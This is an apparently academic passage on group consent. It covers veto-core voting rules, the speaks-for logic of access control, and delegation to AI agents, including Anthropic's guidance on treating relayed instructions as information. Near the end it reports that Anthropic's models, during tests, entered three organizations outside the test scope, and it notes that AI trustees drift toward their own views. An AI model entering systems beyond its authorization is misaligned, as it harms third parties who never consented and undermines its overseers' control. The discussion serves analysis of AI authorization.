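To protect such minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin. For a group of members *S*, let *B*ₛ(*c*) be the set of options that everyone in *S* strictly prefers to *c*, and let *μ*(*B*ₛ(*c*)) be the share of all the options that this set contains. The group *S* blocks *c* if

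1. *μ*(*B*ₛ(*c*)) > 1 − |*S*|/*n*, and
2. nobody in *S* accepts *c*.

The *disapproval veto core* consists of the options that no group blocks. All 61 objectors prefer the other four options to the gas boiler, so the share of options they prefer to it is 4/5. They block the gas boiler because that share is greater than 1 − 61/300, which is about 0.797. With only 60 objectors, 1 − 60/300 is exactly 4/5, so the share is not greater and the gas boiler stays on the list.

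Dong and colleagues also describe the rule as a game in which members have equal budgets to spend on vetoes. If each member has one token, blocking one of five options takes 60 tokens. Members must spend slightly less than they have, so 60 members cannot block an option but 61 can.

The objectors have to agree about more than the gas boiler. If 30 of the 61 ranked the oil boiler last and gas fourth, all of them would still reject gas, but they would share only three options they preferred to it. To veto gas with only three shared options, a group needs more than two fifths of the members, or at least 121 people. The second condition prevents a member from helping to veto an option she accepts.

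The rule provides a useful form of accountability because the cooperative can identify a group responsible for each refusal. Dong and colleagues prove that any rule with this feature that also meets a few other conditions must refuse everything the veto core refuses. The most important condition is that when a united minority faces a majority with opposite preferences, the minority can veto the options it likes least, in proportion to its size.

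However, the rule measures "disproportionate" by how many people object and how they rank the options, not by how badly an option would hurt them. Twenty members whose flats would fill with fumes could not block the gas boiler by themselves, but 61 who disliked its colour could. A group that wants to protect people from serious harm would need a separate rule.

The veto core also cannot serve as a consent rule by itself, because it always leaves at least one option on the list. Suppose all 300 members reject all five options but rank the heat pump first. The share of options they prefer to the heat pump is then 0, which does not exceed 1 − |*S*|/*n* even for the whole membership, where that value is also 0. Nobody can block the heat pump, so the cooperative would have consented to an option that every member had refused.

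### Weighting the veto by acceptance

The *approval-weighted veto core* removes this problem by measuring the objectors against the people who accept the option instead of the whole membership. The group *S* now blocks *c* if nobody in *S* accepts it and

|*S*|/*s*꜀ > 1 − *μ*(*B*ₛ(*c*)).

An option that nobody accepts fails automatically. Any option that fewer than half accept also fails, because its opponents outnumber its supporters, which makes the left side greater than 1.

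If all the other members accept the gas boiler, 51 objectors who rank it last can now block it, since 51/249 is just over 1/5. If only 150 accept it, 31 such objectors are enough. A group of *s* members can be sure of blocking a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options, compared with *s*/*n* under the original rule. This gives small minorities little extra power but gives groups close to half a lot more. A tenth of the members can veto about 11% of the options instead of 10%, while two fifths can veto about 67% instead of 40%.

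The weighted rule also avoids an odd result when new members join. Suppose 61 members have blocked the gas boiler under the original rule by ranking it last, and five newcomers also reject it but rank it fourth. The 61 are now exactly a fifth of the 305 members, so their veto fails, and adding five opponents has returned gas to the list. Under the weighted rule, the newcomers don't change the result, because the number who accept gas is still 239.

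### When a better option is available

The remaining reason for a group to refuse an option concerns the alternatives. If all 300 members accept the heat pump, Dong and colleagues think the group should refuse every option that even one member rejects. Their rule, the *disapproval Smith set*, compares options in pairs. For options *c* and *d*, it counts the members who accept *c* but reject *d*, plus those who reject both but prefer *c*. If this total is at least as large as the corresponding total for *d*, *c* wins or ties. The group consents to the options that can reach every other option through a chain of wins and ties.

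This makes sense for choosing a heating system but is less convincing as a test of permission. A householder who prefers one plumber can still permit another to come. If 299 members accept the gas boiler and everyone accepts the heat pump, the Smith set removes gas from the list. If the heat pump's manufacturer then goes bankrupt, the board must ask the members again about a boiler nearly all of them had accepted. It might be simpler to leave gas on the list and instruct the board to prefer the heat pump.

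### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In CoVal, people ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical questions and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The political data came from surveys about nine elections. For kidney exchange, the researchers used 301 people's views on who should get priority and simulated 100 possible recipients per election. In the Moral Machine data, the voters were 137 countries and the options were 100 policies for self-driving cars. The synthetic elections had 50 computer-generated voters and five options.

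| Dataset | Elections | Veto core passed an option that under half accepted | 50% threshold passed an option that the veto core blocks | Weighted veto core passed other options despite a unanimously accepted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 | 132 of 175 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 | no such option |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 | no such option |
| Kidney exchange | 60 | 60 | 37 | no such option |
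| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 of 60 |

In the typical political election, only 4% of voters supported the least popular option that passed the veto core. The weighted veto core never passed an option that fewer than half accepted or that the original veto core blocks, as the researchers had already proved. It passed roughly as many options as the 50% threshold, so the added protection for minorities made the lists little shorter. Applying the Smith set afterwards removed all the failures in the last column, but it often cut the list of 100 kidney recipients to about one.

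Few of the people behind these data had consented to anything. In CoVal, the researchers assumed that a person accepted every answer she didn't flag. They inferred acceptance of kidney recipients from the weights people gave to features such as those used in allocation, and the Moral Machine data describe countries rather than individuals. The experiments therefore show that the rules often give different results when opinions have realistic patterns, but not how often they would do so for permissions people had actually given.

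### What the rules take for granted

All these rules need a list of members. If the cooperative also counted 60 subtenants, the original veto core would require 73 objectors instead of 61 to block an option they rank last. The rules can't determine whether the subtenants should count.

These rules also need a list of options, which gives power to whoever writes it. Suppose the gas supplier adds five absurd proposals, such as a coal stove in every bedroom, that all 61 objectors rank below gas. The objectors now prefer only four of ten options to the gas boiler, so blocking it would take 181 members, and they lose their veto even though no one has changed their mind about gas. If a rival instead adds five near-copies of the heat pump, 31 objectors are enough. Dong and colleagues varied the number of options from 5 to 50, but they generated the extra options the same way as the others, so the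 experiment did not test deliberate padding.

They also assume that members report truthfully. If only 40 people live beside the flue, 21 others who would accept gas but prefer the heat pump could pretend to reject gas and rank it last. The two groups together would then have the 61 members needed for a veto.

The rules produce one list for everyone. This suits matters that affect the members as a group, such as the boiler, but not claims that each household holds for itself. Even the veto core would not help a household that alone refused to release its energy readings, because a single member out of 300 can block her least preferred option only if there are more than 300 options. The board could still use a list of widely acceptable privacy terms to decide what to offer each household.

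## The speaks-for relation in computer access control

All the rules for combining consents start from a record of who accepted what. When answers arrive over a network, someone first has to establish whose answers they are. Suppose the heating supplier lets customers renew contracts on its website, and a message arrives asking to renew the cooperative's contract for a year. The message carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key could have made and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The supplier's computer can therefore identify the key that signed the message, but the signature alone doesn't establish whether the key is the chair's or whether the chair may renew contracts.

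*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) separates the question of who made a request (authentication) from whom to trust with it (authorization). Lampson and his colleagues, who worked at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, devised a small logic for answering both questions. In their model, a program with an access control list guards each object, such as a file. The program grants requests from anyone on the list and from anyone who speaks for someone on the list. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) sets out the mathematics in more detail.

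### Saying and speaking for

The logic attributes statements to principals, which can be users, keys, programs, offices or groups. "*A* says *s*" means that we can proceed as though *A* had uttered *s*, even if *A* was not present and has never seen *s*. In Hobbes's theory, authors own the words of the actors who represent them in much the same way.

Simple principals combine into compound ones:

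- *A* ∧ *B* ("*A* and *B*") says whatever *A* and *B* both say.
- *A* | *B* ("*A* quoting *B*") says *s* when *A* says that *B* says *s*. It doesn't follow that *B* said it, since *A* may be mistaken or lying.
- *A* as *R* is *A* acting in the role *R*, which the logic treats as *A* quoting *R*.

If the chair reports that household 12 agrees to share its energy readings, the statement belongs to Chair | Household 12 (the chair quoting the household), not to Household 12, so the report does not count as the household's own consent.

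Roles resemble Hobbes's natural and artificial persons, except that the logic assumes that *A* speaks for *A* as *R*, so whatever people say without naming a role counts as said in all their roles. If the chair of a cooperative tells her neighbour "let's get a new boiler", she ordinarily hasn't ordered one for the cooperative, but in the logic she might have. Lampson and colleagues warn principals to be careful about what they say in their own names.

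"*A* speaks for *B*", written *A* ⇒ *B*, means that *A* is equal to *A* ∧ *B*. In other words, *B*'s signature would add nothing to *A*'s. Three principles do most of the work:

- **Transfer.** If *A* ⇒ *B* and *A* says *s*, then *B* says *s*. This follows from the definition, because whatever *A* says, *A* and *B* both say.
- **Deduction.** If *A* says *s*, and *A* says that *s* implies *t*, then *A* says *t*. Every principal also says every logical truth.
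- **Handoff.** If *A* says that *B* ⇒ *A*, then *B* ⇒ *A*. A principal can appoint its own speakers.

Transfer and handoff together yield the *handoff rule*, which lets anyone who speaks for *A* appoint another speaker for *A*. If *C* ⇒ *A* and *C* says that *B* ⇒ *A*, then by transfer *A* also says that *B* ⇒ *A*, and by handoff *B* ⇒ *A* is true.

### From the chair's key to the cooperative

The supplier now needs a reason to believe that the signed message is the cooperative's. Suppose it trusts a public registry that records who holds office in each organization. The registry issues certificates, which are statements signed with its key. Abadi and colleagues also write "*A* controls *s*" to mean that if *A* says *s*, then *s* is true. An access control list is a list of such statements.

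| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registry's key ⇒ Chair, and Registry's key ⇒ Cooperative | The supplier's assumption |
| 2 | Registry's key says (Chair's key ⇒ Chair) | Certificate |
| 3 | Registry's key says (Chair ⇒ Cooperative) | Certificate |
| 4 | Chair's key says "renew" | The signed message |
| 5 | Chair's key ⇒ Chair | Lines 1 and 2, handoff rule |
| 6 | Chair ⇒ Cooperative | Lines 1 and 3, handoff rule |
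| 7 | Chair says "renew" | Lines 4 and 5, transfer |
| 8 | Cooperative says "renew" | Lines 6 and 7, transfer |
| 9 | Cooperative controls "renew" | The supplier's access control list |
| 10 | "Renew" | Lines 8 and 9 |

Lampson and colleagues interpret "read this file" as "it would be a good thing to read this file", because a command is neither true nor false. Line 10 therefore means that it would be a good thing to renew the contract, and the supplier's computer renews it. When a new chair takes office, the registry replaces the certificate in line 2, but the one in line 3 can stay.

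Line 1 gives the registry great power, since the registry could use its key to sign for the cooperative directly. Lampson and colleagues grant that this much trust may seem excessive but argue that it is unavoidable, because anyone the supplier trusts to say which key belongs to the chair could name their own key and sign with it.

The same method fails for the energy readings if each household has its own claim to them, because the list for flat 12's readings should then name Household 12. The supplier could prove that the cooperative says "release the readings", but it would also need Cooperative ⇒ Household 12, and only that household, or someone who speaks for it, can grant that. The logic separates who speaks for the cooperative from what the cooperative controls, much as the canonists separated a body's business from its members' own.

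Abadi and colleagues interpret the logic using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each principal's worlds are those compatible with everything it says, and *A* says *s* if *s* is true in all of *A*'s worlds. The worlds of *A* ∧ *B* are those of *A* together with those of *B*, since both principals say a statement only if it holds in both sets. *A* ⇒ *B* is true when all of *B*'s worlds are among *A*'s, so *B* says everything *A* says. For *A* | *B*, we start from each of *A*'s worlds and take the worlds compatible with what *B* says there.

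### When any member can speak for the group

In Lampson and colleagues' system, a group has no key of its own, and its members are the principals who speak for it. If the cooperative is a group in this sense, the registry certifies that Member 1 ⇒ Cooperative, Member 2 ⇒ Cooperative, and so on up to Member 300. By transfer, if one member says "renew", the cooperative says it too, even if the other 299 members object.

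Lampson and colleagues note that speaking for the US Congress takes a majority of both houses under well-defined procedures, but they use the simplest meaning of speaking for a group, in which each member can do so alone. This works for access control lists, where a group is usually named to save listing every employee who may read a file, because each employee may read it without asking the others. It doesn't work for decisions that belong to the members as a body.

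Handoff makes the problem worse. If one member says that Supplier ⇒ Cooperative, the handoff rule makes that true, and the supplier can then accept its own offers on the cooperative's behalf. Abadi and colleagues declined to adopt handoff as a general axiom because it would let any member of a group add new members. Lampson and colleagues kept it for simplicity, but admitted in a footnote that it is too powerful when the principal is a group.

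If two members contradict each other, the cooperative also ends up saying everything. Suppose one member says "renew" and another says "don't renew". The cooperative then says both, and since a contradiction implies every statement, by deduction it also says that it will sell the building. In terms of possible worlds, the cooperative's worlds must be among those of every member. Two members who contradict each other have no worlds in common, so the cooperative has none. Every statement is then trivially true in all the cooperative's worlds, because there is no world in which it could be false.

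### Joint signatures and thresholds

With a joint principal, the registry can certify only that Chair ∧ Treasurer ⇒ Cooperative, so that neither officer can renew the contract alone. Abadi and colleagues point out that the two need not act together to make the request. They might sign on different days, neither knowing about the other's signature. That would satisfy a bank, but perhaps not Bernard of Parma, who wanted certain decisions made "as a body".

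A requirement that any two of the board's three members agree takes three statements:

- Ines ∧ Paul ⇒ Board
- Ines ∧ Ruth ⇒ Board
- Paul ∧ Ruth ⇒ Board

We can express any *k*-of-*n* threshold with one such statement for every set of *k* members. For 151 of the cooperative's 300 members, that would take about 9 × 10⁸⁸ statements, so a practical system needs a construct that counts signatures. The Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), a certificate scheme from the late 1990s, has one, and so does Delegation Logic, a later policy language.

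Thresholds don't remove every contradiction. In the discursive dilemma, for each condition, two board members say the contract meets it, but two also deny that it meets both. By the three statements above, the Board says all of this, and therefore says everything, because no world is compatible with every statement that at least two members make. A real guard would probably not detect the contradiction, since the checking procedure of Lampson and colleagues only compares the principal making a request with those on the list. But the contradiction shows that a rule about how many members must agree leaves open what they should vote on.

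The logic also handles objections poorly. Adding a statement can let us prove more but never less, so a "no" can't cancel a "yes" the way it does in Hobbes's arithmetic. A rule that 151 members must sign is easy to state, because we can ignore everyone who doesn't sign. A rule that requires a majority of those voting is harder, since whether 80 signatures are enough depends on how many people voted no. A veto raises the same difficulty, because a missing objection may be one that nobody delivered. Lampson and colleagues had a similar problem with membership, since they issued a separate certificate for each member and so could never prove that someone was *not* a member.

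One solution is to have a teller count the votes and announce the result, and have the guard trust the teller's key. This would work for any of the rules for combining consents, including the veto core, but the teller would then handle the difficult part instead of the logic.

### Limiting the subject

Plain speaks-for covers everything a principal might say. Lampson and colleagues mention a qualified version that applies only to certain statements, such as requests to read a particular file. Howell and Kotz extended the logic to cover such restricted delegation in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*. They wanted people to be able to share access with others, who could then share it further, with the option of restricting it at each step.

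The notation *A* ⇒ᴛ *B* means that if *A* says *s*, and *s* is in the set *T*, then *B* says *s*. If *T* contains only one-year renewals of the heating contract, the chair can renew it for one year but not for thirty. Restrictions accumulate along a chain. Suppose the chair lets her deputy speak for her on heating and repairs, and the cooperative lets the chair speak for it on heating and insurance. The deputy can then speak for the cooperative only on heating.

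Restrictions can also settle what the Board votes on. If any two members speak for the Board only on whether to accept the contract, Ines, Paul and Ruth reject it. If any two speak for the Board only on the supply and the price, the Board says that both conditions hold, and the charter's rule then implies that the Board says "accept". The first restriction amounts to voting on the conclusion and the second to voting on the premises, and the contradiction no longer arises under either.

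However, a restricted speaker's statements can, by deduction, have consequences outside the restriction. Suppose the general meeting has resolved that whoever supplies the heat may also put a sign on the roof. The chair may speak only about heating, but when she signs with a supplier, the cooperative also says that this supplier may put up its sign. This isn't necessarily an abuse, since the members agreed to the rule, but anyone drafting a restriction has to consider both what the group has already said and what the speaker may add.

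### The logic and Hobbes's actors

Hobbes's commission corresponds to the set *T*. He left open whether a thirty-year contract signed under a one-year commission is valid for that one year. In the logic, "renew for thirty years" is a different statement from "renew for one year" and lies outside *T*, so the guard rejects the whole request and the chair would have to send another request.

The logic is stricter than Hobbes about feigned authority. He let outsiders deal with an unproven actor at their own risk, but a guard requires proof first. If the caretaker signs "renew" without a certificate, the caretaker still says "renew", but nothing follows about the cooperative, so nothing happens. Lampson and colleagues preferred systems to wrongly refuse some requests rather than wrongly grant any. This is sensible for consent too, since someone wrongly refused can usually ask again.

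Plain speaks-for is closest to Hobbes's authority "without stint". If *A* speaks for *B*, then *B* says whatever *A* says, just as the subjects own whatever the sovereign says. The handoff rule also lets the speaker appoint further speakers, so if the chair says that Nephew ⇒ Cooperative, her nephew can sign for the cooperative too. Sieyès's principle that no delegated power can alter the conditions of its delegation would rule out such appointments.

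But speakers in this logic are easier to remove than Hobbes's sovereign. In Lampson and colleagues' system, a delegation typically lapses after about 30 minutes unless the person who granted it renews it. A registry that keeps its key offline for safety can issue a long-lasting certificate that takes effect only when an online service countersigns it. The service can stop doing so at any time. The cooperative could end a chair's authority the same afternoon without proving that she had done anything wrong.

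We can also write Hobbes's account of how a multitude becomes one person. Each of the 300 members separately says that Chair ⇒ Member *i*. By handoff the chair speaks for every one of them, and by the definition of speaks-for it follows that

Chair ⇒ Member 1 ∧ Member 2 ∧ … ∧ Member 300.

If the chair speaks for each of the 300 members, then when she says "release the readings", they all say it, and no household has a remaining claim. The certificate Chair ⇒ Cooperative implies nothing about what any member says. A contract that begins "the cooperative, on behalf of its members" blurs this difference.

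### What a proof leaves out

A proof's conclusion is only as reliable as its assumptions. Lampson and colleagues present this as a strength, since people can write their assumptions down, work out the consequences and decide whether they like them. But the logic can't show that the first grant of authority was valid. Someone must have said that the chair speaks for the cooperative, and a group with no key of its own can't have said it directly. In the derivation above, the registry said it, and the supplier assumed that the registry could. If the election was rigged, or the chair obtained her certificate by threatening the registrar, lines 1 to 10 would be the same.

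The logic also cannot show whether the speaker serves the represented. A chair who renews with a supplier because it bribed her produces the same signature as one who renews after comparing prices. The proof covers roughly what Pitkin called authorization. An access control list can exclude some speakers. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a file server that refuses a malicious workstation even though a user has logged on to it, but this requires someone to know already that the workstation is malicious.

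In an earlier conference version of their paper, Abadi and colleagues (1992) argue that the meaning of delegation is "purely conventional". A delegate's power depends on what the access control lists allow, and the people who write the lists have to guess what others mean by delegating. A member who clicks "allow the chair to act for me" may be thinking only of the boiler, while the supplier's programmers have put her name on the list for everything. The proof would then be correct, but she would not have consented to most of what it permits.

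### Delegating authority to AI agents

AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks such as booking travel, have revived interest in these questions. If an agent simply speaks for its user, an airline sees a request from the user and cannot tell that a program made it. Lampson and colleagues defined another compound principal for such cases, "*B* for *A*", which keeps both names visible. *A* must delegate and *B* must accept, because a statement by *B* for *A* is backed by both.

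*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that people already use to let a calendar program read their airline bookings. The scheme uses three tokens, or signed records. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and the third, which the user signs, authorizes the agent to act for the user. The third token can also state limits and an expiry date.

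People find it easier to state limits in ordinary language, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" is too vague for a program to enforce reliably. South and colleagues therefore propose that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user then checks. They also warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many approval requests grant them without looking at them properly. A service would then have good evidence that the user approved a request, even though she may not know what she approved.

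The delegator in this scheme is a specific human user. If the cooperative's chair signs the third token, the token proves that the agent acts for her, but the supplier still needs separate evidence that she acts for the cooperative.

Several proposals from 2026 do allow more than one delegator. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes "group delegation", which is valid only if several principals authorize it, for instance *n* out of *m*. It also allows a limit on how many times an agent can pass its authority on, which would deal with the case of the chair's nephew. *SARC* (2026) distinguishes actions that need the authority of all the relevant principals from those that need the authority of any one. In its example, an employee must request a purchase, a manager must approve it and the finance department must release the money. If every member of a cooperative speaks for it, the authority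 of any one member is enough by default. *SARC* calls a silent default of this kind unsafe, because the agent would then act on an incomplete chain of authority.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system in which an organization records who may act for it, within what limits and with what quorum. An AI agent can receive authority from this record but is never a source of it. Each human approval applies to a digital fingerprint of one exact transaction, so the approval no longer matches if anyone changes the payee or the amount. Such specific approval would have answered the complaint in the Reims tract of 1264 about mandates that covered whatever the legate might ask for. The five named writers are executives of ChainIT, which offers the system, so their claims need independent testing.

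Thresholds can also give the AI system itself a vote. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) sets out a rule for releasing money for a job when a person uses an AI assistant and an underwriter insures against losses. If *A*, *U* and *H* stand for valid signatures from the assistant, the underwriter and the human, the condition for release is

*A* ∧ (*U* ∨ *H*).

This rule requires two of three signatures, and one must be the assistant's. The assistant and the underwriter can therefore release the money without the human's signature at that stage, but the human and the underwriter can't release it without the assistant's. An ordinary two-of-three rule would treat the signers equally. There may be good reasons to require the assistant's signature, for instance if the assistant checks the work, but calling the rule "two out of three" would leave out what the human most needs to know.

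Withdrawing authority also works differently in a group. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system that tracks who has delegated to whom. In VERA, an agent shared by several people keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid. This is convenient when two departments use the same agent and one stops. But if Paul and Ruth had each authorized an agent to deal with the heating supplier, Paul could not stop it by withdrawing his authorization. He could if the system required both of them to authorize it.

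These schemes can count signatures once someone has decided who the signers are and how many must sign, but they help less when the signers disagree. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people other than their users, leaves conflict among several principals to future work and mentions proposals to borrow from social choice theory. It also found no demonstrated control that reliably stops an invalid authorization from leading to a consequential action. If the registry mistakenly certified the caretaker as chair, an agent acting for him could hire other agents, and each would have a signed chain of authority leading back to the same mistake.

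## Which conception an AI needs to take one person's consent as a group's

Suppose the outside party has an AI agent handle its dealings with the cooperative. The agent can order work on the heating plant, download the energy readings of every flat and file the papers for converting the cooperative into a company. The chair writes to the agent, "We consent." The agent has to decide which of these things it may now do.

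Each request would normally infringe somebody's claim, so the agent needs to know whether the chair's words have removed that claim. It doesn't need a complete theory of representation to decide this. A mistake may do more damage than a human clerk's, because the same agent may be dealing with hundreds of other buildings and could repeat the mistake in all of them.

### Each conception on its own

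An agent has to consider the purpose of a commission as well as its wording. Suppose the charter lets the chair sign heating contracts of up to ten years on whatever terms she thinks best. The outside party's sales manager has promised her a holiday flat if she signs at twice the market price, and the agent has read the emails. An agent that looked only for authorization would order the work, because her commission is valid and its wording covers the contract. But the members gave her this power so that she could buy heat for them, and a party that bribed her to misuse it can hardly claim that they agreed. If she had just made a bad bargain, the contract would still bind them, since they took that risk when they gave her discretion.

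An agent that relied on likeness might simulate each of the 300 members from their letters and survey answers, then hold a vote among the simulations. Suppose 240 simulations accept the heating contract, and exactly those members would have accepted it at a real meeting. The cooperative still has no contract, because the members never met and nobody appointed the simulations to act in place of a meeting.

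There may not be a single correct result for the simulations to match. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that a group's will has no definite content apart from the procedure for finding it. Polls treat the majority in a random sample as representative, while online platforms such as Pol.is look for statements that otherwise dissimilar people endorse. If the 200 members on the lower floors want the contract and the 100 on the top floors don't, a poll would find the cooperative in favour, but a platform like Pol.is might find no common ground. Revel and Pénigaud think such results can guide a group's own discussions but warn against using them to make binding decisions.

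The paper also discusses Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer interviews a single voter and then decides who should run the country. If the constitution gives the computer this job, its decision may bind people even when its forecasts are poor. Without such a rule, the computer only predicts how people would vote, however accurately. The paper's epigraph comes from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose narrator suspects that people would stop wanting things if someone found the formula for their wants. Similarly, a member who learned that a simulation had predicted her "yes" might refuse for that reason alone. If the readings are hers, that reason is enough, even if it is silly.

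Acting for the members fails differently, because it lets the agent override their refusals. Suppose the readings would help engineers find faults and save each household $200 a year, but 40 households don't want anyone to know when they are at home. The agent decides that the savings outweigh the objections and downloads all 300 sets of readings. Even if it is right about the money, it has treated 40 refusals as errors to correct. It also works for the party that wants the readings, and in experiments AI trustees tended to drift towards their own opinions. Burke trusted his own judgment too, but unlike the agent he was accountable to voters.

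If acceptance were enough, the agent's own belief would create the authority it relies on. Suppose it accepts a message as the chair's whenever it is 95% confident that she wrote it. If a programmer lowered the threshold to 60%, the agent would gain new permissions although no member had done anything. Singh cites the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing, which is acting without the consent one needs, and culpability, which is acting without believing that one has it. An agent that falls for a forged message acts wrongly, even if its mistake excuses it.

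On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed test incidents in which its models had entered three organizations that were not part of the tests. The people running the tests could not consent for those organizations, whatever permission they had given. If a model believed that everything it could reach was part of the test, that may affect who deserves the blame, but it would not mean the organizations had consented. Any benefit they got from learning how weak their defences were would not amount to consent either.

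A digital signature guards against some false beliefs of this kind, but an agent that relies on the speaks-for relation can still release readings wrongly. If a thief copies the chair's key and signs "release the readings", every step of the agent's proof will be correct. The same can happen without theft if the key has no limit on subject and a programmer has listed the cooperative as able to release any flat's readings. The agent should still ask for a signature, since otherwise it can't tell the chair from an impostor, but the signature doesn't show whose claim she can give up.

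### The case for limited authorization

These failures suggest that the agent needs an authorization with limits, which it must match to whoever holds the claim. The argument has four premises:

1. "We consent" permits an act only if it removes the claims that stand against the act.
2. Only the holder of a claim can remove it, either in person or through someone the holder has authorized within limits that cover the act.
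3. If each member holds a claim individually, authority from the body doesn't cover it, so each member's own grant is necessary.
4. Resembling the members or serving their interests can be evidence of what they have granted but can't replace the grant.

The first premise follows from what consent does, although consent isn't the only thing that can make an act permissible. If a pipe bursts while a resident is away, the agent may shut off the water to her flat without asking. It should record that it acted in an emergency, not that she consented, because someone may later cite a record of consent to justify a visit that wasn't urgent.

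The second premise is too strong. A parent can consent for a child who has authorized nobody, and a court can appoint an administrator to sell a bankrupt cooperative's boiler against the members' wishes. The premise should therefore allow authority to come from a rule that binds the holder, such as a law. It requires a grant to cover the particular act, but not to have limits. A member could sign a general power of attorney, and the agent could often rely on it. Limits are still valuable because the agent can check a request against them, whereas with an unlimited grant it would have to guess at the member's purpose.

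One reason to accept the third premise is that a household that has agreed to nothing can still complain after the other 299 have agreed. Members can let the majority decide about their individual rights when they join, but then each member has made a grant by joining. The main worry is that such grants may mean very little. Singh criticizes "notice and choice", in which a company discloses what it will do with people's information and asks them to click "agree". People accept because the terms are complicated and they can't negotiate them. His criteria for valid consent include attention, true beliefs and freedom from domination by the party asking. Consent to a clause on page 40 of a housing agreement, given by someone who urgently needs a flat, may fail all three. It seems reasonable to demand a more specific grant for acts that are harder to undo.

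Under the fourth premise, even very good evidence of what the members want doesn't show what they authorized. Excluding such evidence may seem arbitrary, since an agent never sees a grant itself, only documents and messages. But some of these are evidence of a grant, and others only of a wish. If 280 members tell a surveyor that they remember voting to let the chair sign ten-year contracts, this is good evidence of her commission, whereas their saying that they would like a ten-year contract is not. The members' interests can also help the agent interpret a vague commission. Authority to make "necessary repairs" probably covers a burst pipe in January, which everyone needs fixed, but not a marble floor for the lobby.

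### Objections from democracy, construction and interests

A democrat may object that this view treats a community as a collection of private owners. Citizens live under many laws they never individually authorized, and those laws can be legitimate because everyone had an equal vote. If 299 households want to pool their readings to cut the building's emissions, it seems undemocratic for one refusal to count against them.

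The best reply is that changing a right differs from waiving it for someone. A city council could pass a law requiring buildings to report their readings, which might leave the household with no claim to waive. The agent could then collect the readings under the law, but it would be false to tell the household that it had consented. A cooperative can change its members' rights only as far as the law or the members have allowed. This reply leaves open which rights a majority should be able to change, and democrats disagree about that.

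Democrats also object that if agents act as soon as an officer with a valid key says yes, the chair can commit the cooperative before the members have heard about the proposal. For acts that are hard to undo, the agent could notify the members and wait a week. The delay would give the members time to withdraw the chair's authority, though it wouldn't give her any authority she lacked.

Constructivists would say that the agent helps to create the representatives it claims to be looking for. Suppose every energy company in a city uses agents that deal only with people who hold a certificate from the registry. An informal group of tenants would then have to appoint an officer or go unheard, and the officer might soon change the tenants' view of what they have in common. Constructivists are largely right about how groups form, and this gives agents a good reason to listen to people without certificates,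 particularly when they object to something. But it doesn't show that the tenants have given up any claims while their group is forming, and the agent can still ask each of them about the claims they hold individually.

The harder case is a claim that people hold jointly without any organization, such as a village's customary right to graze its animals on a hillside. No villager can waive it alone, and nobody has authority to speak for them all. On the candidate view, the agent has to wait even if most of the villagers would welcome the deal. That is a drawback of the view, and the delay may hurt the villagers more than the company.

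The interest-based objection is that consent matters only because it usually protects people's interests. When an agent can protect those interests better without consent, there seems to be no good reason to insist on a grant of authority. Pitkin's work from the 1960s offers some support for this objection. As Singh reports, she argued that Locke's consent of the governed is empty because he counts people as consenting merely by living in a country. She thought people should consider the moral character of their government instead.

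This may well be the right way to judge a government, since few people get a chance to refuse one. A household can easily refuse to share its readings, so the agent need not invent a tacit agreement or ask whether the outside party deserves one. A defender of interests could add that people usually have a strong interest in controlling what others know about them. The two views would then agree in most cases, but not when the agent is confident that a household is harming itself by refusing. In that case, the household seems entitled to refuse even if refusing is a mistake.

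### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) lists three parties whose instructions its model Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, "operators" who build products with Claude, and users. Anthropic calls them Claude's principals, a different use of the word from that in access control. The three generally rank in that order, although operators can't override certain protections for users. Operators also can't give users more trust than operators themselves have, which resembles Hobbes's rule that nobody can authorize an act he has no right to do.

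If the outside party uses Claude as its agent, the outside party is the operator. The chair is a user if she writes through the operator's website. If she is only the other side in a negotiation, she is what Anthropic calls a non-principal, whose interests Claude should consider without representing them. Her rank affects how far Claude should follow her instructions, but "we consent" is supposed to remove a claim, not instruct Claude, and rank is a poor guide to who holds claims. For example, a resident with no role in the conversation may have a claim over her flat's readings that the operator, who ranks highest, does not have.

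Anthropic's rule about relayed text fits consent better. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not commands. The same goes for what one copy of Claude reports to another. So if the chair wrote in an email that all the households had agreed, Claude would treat this as information about their agreement, which it could check. Anthropic also tells Claude to be more wary of unverified messages that would let it do more than of those that ask for more caution. By the same reasoning, the agent could act on an unverified message withdrawing a household's consent but should verify one granting it. This works for readings, though a prankster could stop an urgent repair by sending a false withdrawal.

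When Claude can't verify a request, Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. If 1,000 chairs each agree to a one-year heating contract and ten of them lack the power to do so, someone has to undo ten contracts. If ten chairs wrongly release the readings of 300 flats each, 3,000 households permanently lose their privacy.

Neither the ranking of principals nor the rule about emails covers when one person's word counts as a group's. Anthropic does address this for one group, itself. Its decisions are those made through its "official processes", and Claude should no longer treat people inside the company who bypass those processes as legitimate. Claude should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If Claude treated the cooperative the same way, it would look for the procedure in the charter and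 wouldn't take an officer's word for the result.

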